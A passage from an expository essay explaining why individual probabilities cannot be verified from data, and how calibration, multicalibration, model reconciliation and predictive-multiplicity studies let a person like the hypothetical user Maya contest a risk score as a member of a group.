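This is 0 for a perfect forecast and never more than 1/2. A forecaster has approximate individual calibration, with tolerance ε and failure probability δ, if

P(err(*X*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the error must be at most 0.05 for at least 90% of people.

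Their Proposition 1 concerns deterministic forecasters, which always give the same forecast for the same features. It assumes that every exact set of features has probability zero, so no two people in a dataset match. The proposition covers any test that uses the data to answer yes or no to whether such a forecaster is individually calibrated. If the test has some probability κ above zero of returning yes, there is another distribution of people and outcomes for which it returns yes at least as often, even though the forecaster fails the definition for every ε below 1/4 and every δ below 1. Only a useless test, one that always returns no, would avoid this mistake.

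The proof builds the bad world from the original one. For each possible person, Zhao and colleagues draw one value from that person's distribution and make it the person's certain outcome. Each full set of draws gives one frozen world. Because nobody appears twice in the data, a dataset from a randomly drawn frozen world has exactly the same distribution as one from the original world. The test therefore returns yes with probability κ on average across the frozen worlds, and so with probability at least κ in one of them.

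In a frozen world, a person's outcome always falls at the same percentile *u* of the forecast. The formula then gives an error of *u*²/2 + (1 − *u*)²/2, which has a minimum of 1/4 when *u* is 1/2, so the forecaster is wrong by at least 1/4 for everybody. The proof therefore does not rule out verifying a tolerance of 1/4 or more, but that is at least half the largest possible error. The other exception is a failure probability of 1, which allows the forecast to be wrong for everyone, so any forecast meets the definition.

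Therefore, no learning method can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster of this kind from such data, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test. Zhao and colleagues also show that nobody can verify calibration in *every* large group. In a frozen world, they divide people by whether each person's outcome falls in the upper or lower half of their forecast. At least one group contains half the population or more, and the forecast is badly wrong for that group. Hu uses the same trick to form the group of people whom the model got wrong.

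### Intervals that must hold for each person

A forecaster might promise only a range of outcomes instead of a whole distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who tells patients to expect their blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 mmHg and wants to be right 95% of the time. A technique called conformal prediction can guarantee this across all patients without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. But if patients under 25 make up 4% of the clinic, the doctor could be wrong about all of them and right about 99% of the others, and still be right about 95% overall.

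Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. If *C(X)* is the interval for a new patient with features *X* and outcome *Y*, and α is the permitted error rate, the requirement is

P(*Y* ∈ *C(X)* | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every *x*.

Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Any method that meets this requirement gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every *x* whose own probability is zero.

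A proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), shows why. The proof starts with any patient description and an absurd outcome, such as a fall of 500 mmHg, and changes the population so that one patient in a billion has exactly that description and outcome. A study of 10,000 patients has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a patient, so the method almost always receives the same data as before. But in the changed population, anyone with that description is certain to have the absurd outcome, so the interval must include it at least 95% of the time. Because the added patients can be made as rare as we like, the same must be true in the original population. This reasoning applies to every other outcome too, so the interval must include each possible value at least 95% of the time.

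A doctor could satisfy the requirement by giving, 95% of the time, an interval that contains every number and, the rest of the time, an empty one. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method with this guarantee is just as uninformative when the real population is simple and well behaved. This is because the guarantee must hold in any population.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability itself, leaving aside whether a margin of error for one person makes sense. She required only that 95% of people's intervals contain their true probability. If everyone's chance is 0.5, her formula gives a minimum average interval length of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's chance is 0.8, the minimum is 0.875. More data does not lower these minimums, because it cannot rule out world B, where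 each person's probability is 0 or 1. The intervals must therefore include 0 or 1 often enough to meet the 95% requirement in that world too.

### What guarantees for groups recover

Guarantees for groups are possible. Suppose a statistician fits a model, tests it on 99 other patients and ranks its errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 6 mmHg, the interval for the next patient is the prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. When that patient's error is added to the ranking, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest and therefore within the interval.

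To guarantee 95% coverage for men and for women separately, the statistician ranks the errors within each group. This works for any fixed set of groups that do not overlap. Each group needs at least 19 patients with known outcomes. With fewer, even using the largest error seen so far as the limit does not guarantee 95% coverage, so the interval becomes infinite.

Barber and colleagues also handle overlapping groups by giving each person the widest interval that any of their groups requires. This works if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, but fails if the groups are so varied that almost any subset of the people in the dataset matches one of them.

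Barber and colleagues also considered a guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% accuracy overall. If the doctor is wrong about only 0.5% of patients, then even if all those patients belong to one group with a tenth of the population, the error rate in that group is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better. If errors follow the same bell curve for everyone, the intervals are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. For groups as small as 0.1% of the population, they are about twice as wide as ordinary ones.

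Another approach gives more weight to people who resemble the new patient. But *Colorful Pinball* (2025) warns that this works poorly when there are many features, because few people then closely resemble each other. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) replaces the individual guarantee with a condition on weighted averages over many cases. Multicalibration does something similar for yes-or-no scores. All these methods can keep Maya's group from being neglected, provided somebody included it, but none guarantees that the number is right for her.

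### Forecasts that include a random draw

Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic forecasters, and they avoided it by adding randomness. Their program takes a person's features and a random number as input, so it can give the same person a different forecast each time it runs. The definition of individual calibration then averages over both the random numbers and the person's possible outcomes.

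Suppose Maya applies for a loan. Her true credit rating is 600, but the bank's program estimates 610. A fixed forecast centred on 610 is too high every time. The program could instead draw a new centre each time from a bell curve around 610 with a standard deviation of 50, then report a bell curve of the same width around that centre. Her true rating would be below the centre in 58% of draws and above it in 42%, and more noise would bring both figures closer to 50%. The program would then be nearly calibrated for Maya, even though its best estimate is still 10 points too high.

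Zhao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for individual calibration that an auditor can check with one outcome per person. The auditor can rerun the program with new random numbers, but can observe Maya's year only once. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that individual calibration means less for a randomized forecaster than for a fixed one. Averaging the draws destroys it, and a program can achieve it trivially by making its forecasts extremely wide. They therefore also train the program to keep its forecasts narrow.

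Maya receives only one draw. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, the bank approves an applicant if the forecast gives at most a 25% chance that their rating is below the minimum. Here the forecast's centre must be about 624 or higher, which happens in 39% of draws. The bank would refuse Maya in the other 61%, although she qualifies. A fixed forecast centred on 610 with a standard deviation of 15 would have approved her every time. Letting her ask for new draws would not solve the problem, because applicants who do not qualify could keep asking too.

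The benefits go mainly to groups and to the bank. When Zhao and colleagues predicted neighbourhood crime rates, putting more weight on individual calibration reduced the error in the worst-served groups without anyone naming those groups in advance, but it made the forecasts less precise. Randomized forecasts helped their simulated bank when customers exploited its mistakes, but hurt it when customers applied at random. They left yes-or-no outcomes for future work because percentiles have no natural meaning when there are only two possible results, so the method does not apply to a score like Maya's 0.8 for "malicious".

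### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Randomness can also make a good record misleading. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be calibrated over a long sequence without knowing anything about the process behind it. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses every outcome, as long as the opponent chooses each one before seeing the forecaster's random draw.

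The opponent easily beats a forecaster who does not use randomness. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

A simplified version of the method, which Foster published a year later, shows how randomness helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and checks how often it has rained after each. If one value has been exactly right so far, or is still unused, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, it must have rained too often after forecasts of 0, since it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days, and too rarely after forecasts of 1, since it cannot rain on more than 100%. So there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.4 and 0.5, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.

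The forecaster then chooses between 0.4 and 0.5 at random. Rain would improve the record of 0.5 and worsen that of 0.4, and a dry day would do the opposite. If the forecaster chooses with the right odds, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel, whatever the opponent does. Over time the calibration error becomes small, and the forecaster can make it as small as they like by using more closely spaced probabilities.

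This forecaster has looked only at past forecasts and results, not at the weather. A company could in principle produce a calibrated record about its users in the same way, without examining anything they did. Most classifiers do not work like this, and the method requires the forecaster to learn each result before making the next forecast. Still, a calibrated record does not prove that the company has any insight into its users. An overseer can learn more by comparing the company's squared error with a rival's, because a forecaster who knows nothing will usually have a larger error than one who knows something.

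### When the proofs do not apply

The proofs assume that nobody shares Maya's exact features. If 1,000 people do, the company can estimate the rate among them to within a few percentage points, although Maya could still differ from the other 999 in ways the company did not record.

Even a few pairs of people with matching profiles help. Lee and Barber (2021) proved in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that assumption-free intervals can shrink as data accumulate if the number of distinct profiles is well below the square of the number of people observed. Suppose each user's record consists of 20 yes-or-no features, which allows about a million profiles, all equally common. Among 10,000 users, there will be about 48 matching pairs. About half of those pairs will have different results in the world where everyone's chance is 0.5, and none will in the world where the profile fixes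 the result. With 40 features, there are about a trillion profiles and almost certainly no matching pairs, so this test is impossible.

Reviewers can also estimate how often one person's requests break the rules if they observe enough of them, such as 500 of Maya's requests, and her behaviour stays much the same. They cannot use this method for an event that happens only once, such as her first month with an account.

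Strong assumptions can fill the gap if there is a good reason to believe them. A child of two carriers of cystic fibrosis has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease because of how genes pass from parents to children. The usual odds for dice and roulette wheels have similar justifications, although Höltgen notes that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat the roulette odds in the 1960s with a device that predicted where the ball would land. For people's behaviour, it is common to assume that similar people have similar probabilities. Zhao and colleagues warn that such assumptions are hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features grows. With a million people, a standard formula for the error, leaving out constants, gives about 0.01 for one feature and 0.53 for 20.

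Finally, the company needs no probability for a fact that it can check directly, such as whether a client hired Maya.

### Who has to prove what

Outside these exceptions, the company cannot show that 0.8 is right for Maya, and she cannot show from the same data that it is wrong, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose. Every appeal will fail if users must prove their own probability wrong, and a company can never use a score if it must first prove it right for each person. A legislature might want one of those results, but it should understand the effect of the rule before choosing it.

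It is more reasonable to ask each side for evidence it could have. The company can report how often its scores were right in named groups of users, and Maya can supply facts that the score left out. She can also object if the company advertises its scores as accurate for each individual. She needs no data about herself to do that, because data on people observed only once could not support the company's claim.

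## Proofs that a model can be corrected group by group

An overseer who finds that the company's scores are too high for some group of users can also work out how to correct them. Computer scientists have proved that a company can repeat such corrections across a large collection of overlapping groups, and that each correction makes the model more accurate overall. Maya can ask the company to make these corrections, although the proofs do not establish the right probability for her.

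### Calibration in many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which means calibration within every group in a stated collection, including groups that overlap. The aim was to prevent a kind of careless discrimination, such as a bank's algorithm giving everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The scores may be calibrated for the community as a whole, yet the bank turns away members who would have repaid. Multicalibration prevents this if the bank could have identified the qualified members from its data and the collection includes them as a group.

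In the definition, *S* stands for a group and *S_v* for the members of that group who score *v*. A model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if

|*v* − average probability in *S_v*| ≤ α, for every group *S* in the collection and every score *v*.

With α = 0.05, for example, between 75% and 85% of the security testers who score 0.8 should be malicious, and the same range applies to people who score 0.8 in every other group. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group, so a few people with an unusual score do not affect whether a model meets it. The definition uses underlying probabilities, which nobody can observe, but in a large group their average is close to the share of people for whom the outcome occurs.

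How much this protects people depends on which groups are in the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every large enough group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 such combinations. The collection leaves out groups that somebody can form only after learning the results, like the one Hu used to show that no imperfect model is calibrated for every group. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses weights instead of strict membership, so an overseer could, for example, give more weight to users whose income depends on their accounts.

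Multicalibration does not give every group the same rate of false positives. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecaster gave A's two dry days an 80% chance of rain and B's eight dry days only 20%. But nobody could have identified A's two dry days in advance. Likewise, Maya cannot prove that the scores are miscalibrated for her group just by showing that the company flags a larger share of harmless people in her group than in others.

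### Correcting one group after another

The simplest version of the procedure only makes each group's average score right:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. For each group in the collection, compare the average score with the share of members for whom the outcome occurred.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift every member's score by that gap. Raise any score that falls below 0 to 0, and lower any score above 1 to 1.
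4. Repeat until every group's gap is within the tolerance.

A company can also start from an existing model's scores. Suppose one of the company's services has 50,000 users, and 1,000 of them (2%), including Maya, have business accounts and ask about software flaws. They all score 0.80, but an investigation confirms that only 550 of them (55%) are malicious. The company therefore lowers all 1,000 scores by 0.25, to 0.55. If it suspends accounts that score 0.80 or higher, Maya should get hers back.

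The shift raises the squared error for the 550 malicious members from 0.04 to 0.2025 and lowers it for the 450 harmless members from 0.64 to 0.3025. The group's average squared error falls from 0.31 to 0.2475, a drop of 0.0625, which is the square of the 0.25 shift. Since the group makes up 2% of users, the average squared error over all users falls by 0.02 × 0.0625 = 0.00125.

The same calculation works for any group. If a person has score *f* and outcome *y*, adding Δ to the score lowers their squared error by

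(*f* − *y*)² − (*f* + Δ − *y*)² = 2Δ(*y* − *f*) − Δ².

Because Δ is the group's gap, the average of *y* − *f* over its members is Δ. The average fall within the group is therefore 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ², and the fall averaged over all users is Δ² times the group's share of users.

The procedure must stop because every shift lowers the squared error, which cannot go below zero. The squared error starts at 0.25 if everyone scores 0.5. Suppose each group contains at least 2% of users and the tolerance is 0.05. Every shift then lowers the squared error by more than 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005, so there can be at most 5,000 shifts, however many groups the collection contains.

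Correcting the model for a second group can change Maya's score again. Her account is one of 2,000 on this service (4%) that are more than a year old. Of those 2,000 people, 500 also belong to her first group, and the other 1,500 score 0.35. An investigation confirms that 600 of the 2,000 (30%) are malicious.

| Group corrected | Average score | Confirmed rate | Shift | Fall in squared error | Maya's new score |
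|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts asking about flaws | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.55 |
| Accounts over a year old | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00040 | 0.45 |
| Business accounts asking about flaws, again | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

The older accounts now average about 0.31, close enough to 0.30 for the procedure to stop if the tolerance is 0.02. Maya's score has gone from 0.80 to 0.55, then 0.45, then 0.50, although nobody has learned anything new about Maya herself.

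The final 0.50 could still be badly wrong for the 500 people who belong to both groups. Given the two confirmed rates, anywhere from 50 to 500 of them could be malicious, or 10% to 100%. As with Alfred at the rodeo, the answer depends on the overlap, but here the company has investigated everyone involved, so it can count the malicious users in both groups. Maya should ask it to add the overlap to the collection as a separate group.

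A model can have the right average for a group and still be miscalibrated. If everyone in a group has a one-in-two chance of being malicious, a model that gives half of them 0 and the other half 1 has the right average but gives every person the wrong probability. The full procedure therefore divides each group into subgroups of people with similar scores and shifts the scores only in subgroups where they are wrong on average, skipping any that are too small to measure. Each shift still lowers the squared error, so this version also stops eventually.

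In the full version, each shift changes who has similar scores, so each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones. After many comparisons on the same data, the corrections may fit only the people in that data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the information the procedure gets from each comparison. If a score is close enough to the rate, the procedure gets only confirmation of that. Otherwise, it gets a slightly noisy estimate of the rate. They borrowed the technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record.

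### What the corrections cost

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that anyone can turn an existing model into a multicalibrated one while raising its squared error by less than six times the tolerance. When the tolerance is small, this answers a company that might object that the corrections would spoil a good model. The guarantee is weak at a tolerance of 0.05, because the limit on the increase is then 0.3, and a model that gives everyone 0.5 has a total error of only 0.25. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that the model becomes more accurate if the corrections change its scores a lot.

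A better objection is that multicalibration can require more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes, apart from logarithmic factors, how the amount of data required grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. It grows in proportion to 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, and to 1/ε³ for multicalibration if the number of groups can grow as the error shrinks. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much data for ordinary calibration and 1,000 times as much for multicalibration. With a fixed list of groups, multicalibration also requires data in proportion to 1/ε². Ten groups, for instance, divide people into at most 1,024 combinations, and the company can estimate the rate in each. A regulator who wants very accurate scores may do better to name a short list of groups than to demand calibration for every group a computer can find.

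The measure of error in these results can also hide large errors in small groups. It multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of all users, so a gap of 0.25 in Maya's group, which is 2% of users, counts as only 0.005. A company could truthfully report a multicalibration error below 0.01 while its scores were off by 0.25 for everyone in her group. The 2017 definition measures the gap within each group, so it would show the full 0.25. Anyone reading an audit needs to know which measure it uses.

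Even measuring the error can take a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that an auditor sometimes needs data on more than √*d*/(90ε²) people, where *d* reflects how varied the groups in the collection are. With *d* = 100 and ε = 1/1,200, that is 160,000 people. This minimum applies even if the auditor has unlimited computing power and the model gives everyone the same score.

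Computing time has also discouraged companies. The 2017 procedure checks the groups one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time must grow as some power of the number of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that Meta uses. Engineers list features, such as age and country, instead of groups. The program builds decision trees from those features and the model's scores to find where the scores are wrong. It corrects them and repeats until accuracy on separate data stops improving. With 1,000 groups, this added about 20 microseconds to each prediction, compared with about 5,000 for an implementation of the 2017 procedure.

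Tax and colleagues also compared the methods on 11 public datasets. When they checked a very large set of groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average and the 2017 procedure reduced it by 1.4%. When they checked a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the 2017 procedure by 36%. The 2017 procedure is therefore much more useful when somebody has named the groups, as Maya would.

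Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In a trial on 120 of them, it improved log loss, another measure of how far forecasts are from outcomes, for 88.7% of the models. Some of the others got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. This deployment makes it hard for a large company to argue that correcting scores group by group is impractical, provided it has confirmed outcomes to correct them with.

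### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A model could pass a check on group averages and fail a cleverer one. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, therefore proposed a more general aim, which is that no test in a stated class should be able to tell real outcomes from ones that the model simulates. To simulate an outcome for Maya, a program tosses a weighted coin that marks her as malicious 80% of the time. A test *A* takes a person and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The model succeeds if, for every test in the class,

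|P(*A* = 1 with real outcomes) − P(*A* = 1 with simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε.

One possible test returns 1 when a user belongs to Maya's 2% group and the outcome is "malicious". With the company's original scores, it returns 1 for 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of users in the simulation and 0.02 × 0.55 = 1.1% in reality. The difference is 0.005, so the model fails this test if ε is 0.001 but passes if ε is 0.01.

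Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival.

| Access | What the board can use |
|---|---|
| None | Patients' files, with real or simulated outcomes |
| Sample | The same files, plus the program's score for each patient |
| Query | All of this, plus scores for any other patient the board describes |
| Code | All of this, plus the program itself |

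The aim is closely equivalent to getting the average right in every group when the tests have no access to the scores, and to multicalibration when they have sample access. Query and code access allow stronger tests. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for some populations, a model may need far more computing time than the stronger tests it has to pass, assuming that certain patterns in networks are hard to count.

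They conclude that auditors of risk scores should have at least query access. With the same computing power, an auditor who can query the program may be able to run much stronger tests than one who sees only past scores. In Maya's case, the auditor could resubmit her record with the client's authorisation added and see whether the score changes.

Scores could pass every feasible test and still be wrong. In world B, where coin tosses had already settled what each user would do, a score of 0.5 for everyone passed because the records did not show how the coins landed. It would also pass if the records contained the results but no computer could work them out in a reasonable time. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can expose.

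### When two models disagree

If nobody knows which group to name, comparing the model with a rival model can reveal one. Roth and colleagues built the procedure Reconcile on this idea. Suppose an association of security testers trains its own model, and its scores differ from the company's by more than 0.2 for 5,000 of the 50,000 users. Reconcile splits these 5,000 into the 3,000 who score higher under the company's model and the 2,000 who score higher under the association's.

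Among the 3,000, the company's scores average 0.70 and the association's average 0.40, so at least one model is off by 0.15 or more, whatever the confirmed rate is. If the rate is 0.55, both are off by 0.15. If it is 0.45, the company's model is off by 0.25 and the association's by 0.05.

Suppose the rate is 0.45. The company lowers its scores for all 3,000 people by 0.25, which reduces its squared error by 0.06 × 0.0625 = 0.00375. If Maya is one of them, her score drops from 0.80 to 0.55. The procedure then compares the two models again and looks for the next correction.

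The general proof follows the same steps. Let α be the share of people for whom the two models differ by more than ε. When Reconcile splits these people in two, at least one part contains a share of α/2 or more. Within that part, the same model always gives the higher score, by more than ε, so the two models' averages differ by more than ε. At least one model's average is therefore ε/2 or more away from the true rate. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Reconcile rounds its shifts, which can reduce this gain by up to half, so the squared error is guaranteed to fall by at least αε²/16.

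If the models start with squared errors *B*₁ and *B*₂, the theorem therefore limits the number of rounds to

16(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(αε²).

At the end, the two models' predictions differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people, and neither model's squared error has increased.

Having two models also avoids the weakness that Foster and Vohra found in calibration tests. Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Alvaro Sandroni that the same weakness affects every test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass. Later work showed that tests comparing two forecasters can distinguish one who knows the true probabilities from one who does not.

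Reconcile requires a company to accept a different kind of model from the one it started with. For example, the company may want its model to remain a short list of rules, but the corrected model may no longer be one. If the company refuses the corrections, two equally accurate models can continue to disagree.

Roth and Tolbert later gave an example in which two models start with squared errors of at most 0.1 and must agree to within 0.05 for 95% of people, with at most a 5% chance of failure. They calculated that this would take about 800 rounds and data on fewer than 34,000 people, but these figures omit constant factors. With the constants in the theorem above, the limit is 25,600 rounds. A computer can still run that many quickly, but the amount of data is more of a concern. The explicit formula from Roth and colleagues requires data on about a billion people even to keep disagreements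 below 10% of the population. This is a worst-case figure, and real models may need far less, but a company can't count on 34,000 people being enough.

### Is one person's probability contestable?

Roth and colleagues conclude that individual probabilities are unknowable but "contestable". A rival can contest the company's model in this way, but it is less clear that Maya can contest her own number.

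Even if two models agree for 99% of a million users, they may still disagree about the other 10,000. Roth and colleagues discuss a hypothetical person in this group, Kasey. They suggest that a panel of experts could decide such cases or, since there are few of them, that the company could use whichever score is better for the person. Maya can reasonably ask for the same treatment if she is in Kasey's position. But people who appeal are not a random sample of users, so the models may disagree about much more than 1% of them.

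The guarantee is even weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share μ of users, the average scores that two reconciled models give it can differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 0.05, that limit is 0.15 for a group containing half of all users. For Maya's 2% group it is 2.55, which is meaningless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Her whole group could be among the 5% of people on whom the models still disagree. Lowering her group's limit to 0.10 would require an α of 0.001. The data needed grows roughly with 1/α³, so this would take about 125,000 times as much data.

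Both sides also have to accept the data. Suppose the company's investigators were quicker to call someone with a high score malicious. The confirmed rate for Maya's group would then be too high, and correcting the scores to match it would preserve the investigators' mistake. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration does not deal with unfair data.

The company must also have seen the outcomes. If it suspended everyone in Maya's group, it has no rate of later misuse to use in correcting their scores.

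Even when all these conditions hold, two models can agree and both be wrong. Each correction brings a model's scores closer to the true probabilities on average. But Reconcile stops once the models agree, which may happen long before either is accurate for each person.

Chang and colleagues present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem. But Roth and colleagues say it does not resolve the problem but makes it unimportant in practice, because people who agree on the data will rarely face two models that recommend different actions.

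Roth and Tolbert explain the difference by separating one prediction from a model that makes predictions for everyone. If two models disagree about many people, they can be tested on that group, so they cannot both remain equally well supported. Two conflicting predictions about Maya can be tested only on a group of one, so Roth and Tolbert conclude that the problem shrinks across many people but remains for one person. That seems right, and it means that Maya's best chance is to turn her complaint into one about a group.

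### Naming a group and getting its scores corrected

Roth and colleagues describe how a company could build this kind of challenge into its model. The company sets aside data on people whose outcomes it knows, and a challenger submits a rule that defines a group. The program multiplies the group's share of users by its gap and compares the result with a minimum. It adds a little random noise to the comparison so that it can safely reuse the data. If the result is large enough, it accepts the challenge and corrects the scores. Otherwise, it rejects the challenge because the group is too small or the scores are already close.

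For Maya's group, the result is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so she would lose if the minimum were 0.01. Halving the minimum requires about eight times as much data. But the same data can serve a very large number of challenges, although the company must replace it after a certain number succeed.

An overseer can check a single group with much less data. Investigating about 385 randomly chosen members of a large group is enough to estimate the group's rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The investigators should not see the scores, and the overseer should define the group before seeing the results. If an auditor searched all 77,520 combinations of four features and applied the usual 5% standard to each, about 3,900 would look wrong by chance even if the model were perfect. An auditor who finds a group by searching should therefore check it again on new data.

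Maya can name the group and explain why the model might misjudge it, for example because testers and intruders send similar requests. She will rarely have the data to do the audit herself, so she needs the company, a regulator or a court to order one, and she may or may not have a legal right to that. If the audit finds a gap, she can ask the company to correct the whole group's scores and reconsider every suspension that depended on them.

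The company may resist because the correction also helps the group's malicious members. In the example, the scores of all 550 of them drop to 0.55 along with Maya's, below a threshold of 0.8. The company would then have good reason to look for something that separates them from the harmless members, such as a contract that a client can confirm. If Maya has one, that would help her more than the correction did. But asking for the audit is also a risk for her, because if the confirmed rate for her group turned out to be 0.90, the same procedure would raise her score from 0.80 to 0.90.

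## How far equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Maya's score also depends on which model the company chose. Models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same person different scores, which is called predictive multiplicity. Medicine has the longest record of measuring it, because doctors often have several formulas for the same risk and can apply them all to the same patients.

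### Several risks for one patient

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews comparisons of models that are about equally accurate. In one, Lemeshow and colleagues (1995) applied two formulas for the risk of death to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The formulas had similar calibration and were about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. Their average predictions differed by only 1 percentage point, but the two probabilities were 10 to 20 points apart for 19.1% of patients and more than 20 points apart for another 19.8%. The formulas used 12 and 13 risk factors, with only three in common.

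Stern uses six imaginary patients to show how equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Three of the patients will have some event, such as a heart attack. There are nine ways to sort the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. All nine are calibrated, with scores of 0.67 for the high-risk group and 0.33 for the low-risk group, and all have a squared error of 0.22. Yet every patient is high-risk under some of them and low-risk under others. Stern formed the groups knowing who would have the event, so the example proves that equally good models can disagree about everyone, but it would take data to show how often they do.

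Much larger studies have since looked at QRISK, a set of formulas that family doctors in England use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues built six versions from the records of 3,855,660 patients, each adding something to the one before. They then took the women whose risk was 9% to 10% under version A and checked their risk under the other versions.

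| Version | What it added | Range covering 95% of these women |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point: the risk factors in QRISK2 | 9% to 10% (by selection) |
| B | The extra risk factors in QRISK3, such as migraine | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart muscle, and heavy use of health care | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| D | The date | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| E | The region | 4.6% to 15.5% |
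| F | More realistic values for missing measurements | 4.4% to 16.3% |

The C statistic, the usual measure of accuracy, barely changed. It is the chance that, of two random patients, the one with the higher score has the event sooner. In every version, it was 0.86 or 0.87 for women and 0.84 or 0.85 for men. Version A's 95% confidence interval for these women ran, on average, only from 9.1% to 9.9%. That interval is calculated with the list of risk factors fixed, so it leaves out most of the variation in the table.

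Guidelines at the time advised doctors to consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at a risk of 10%. Pate and colleagues estimated that version A put 6.7 million people in England above 10%, and that version F would put 3.8 million of those people below it.

Most of that shift occurred because heart disease and stroke had been getting rarer by about 4% a year, and versions A to C ignored the date. An overseer could see that these versions' predictions were too high by comparing them with recent results. So this part of the disagreement is evidence of a mistake in some of the models, not just of a free choice between them.

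The same caution applies to *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), which compared 19 techniques on 3.66 million patients. All had C statistics of about 0.87 and squared errors of about 0.03. For patients with a risk of about 10% under QRISK3, one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) gave risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network gave risks of 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% under QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below that level under another model.

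But these models were not all equally good. Many patients moved away or died of other causes within ten years, and the machine-learning models counted them as people who never developed heart disease, which made the predicted risks too low. The neural network's predictions mostly ranged from 23.2 points lower to 0.1 points higher than QRISK3's, so nearly all the differences were in the direction this mistake would produce. The mistake does not explain all the disagreement, though. Among patients whom QRISK3 rated almost identically, the random forest's predictions still spanned 6 points, and Li and colleagues found similar variability after they removed the patients with incomplete records.

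### Why the accuracy figures hide the gap

The C statistic depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues point out that a model could give everyone who has the event a probability just above 50.2% and everyone else exactly 50%. That model would have a perfect C statistic of 1 even though its probabilities would be useless.

Squared error depends on the size of the scores, but large mistakes about a few people hardly affect it. Suppose a model gives one patient in 20 a risk of 5%, half their true risk of 10%. That raises the model's squared error over all patients by 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, which would be easy to miss in a total of 0.03.

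A company that reports one accuracy figure has therefore said little about how much its scores depend on the choice of model. Measuring that requires comparing the scores that different models give each person.

### Training the same model again

Even a company that never changes its method could have ended up with a different model, because it could have trained on different people. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, explain how to measure this with a technique called bootstrapping:

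1. Draw people at random from the training data until the new sample is as large as the original. The same person can come up more than once.
2. Train a new model on that sample, repeating every step of the original method.
3. Use the new model to score everyone in the original data.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times and look at the range of scores for each person.

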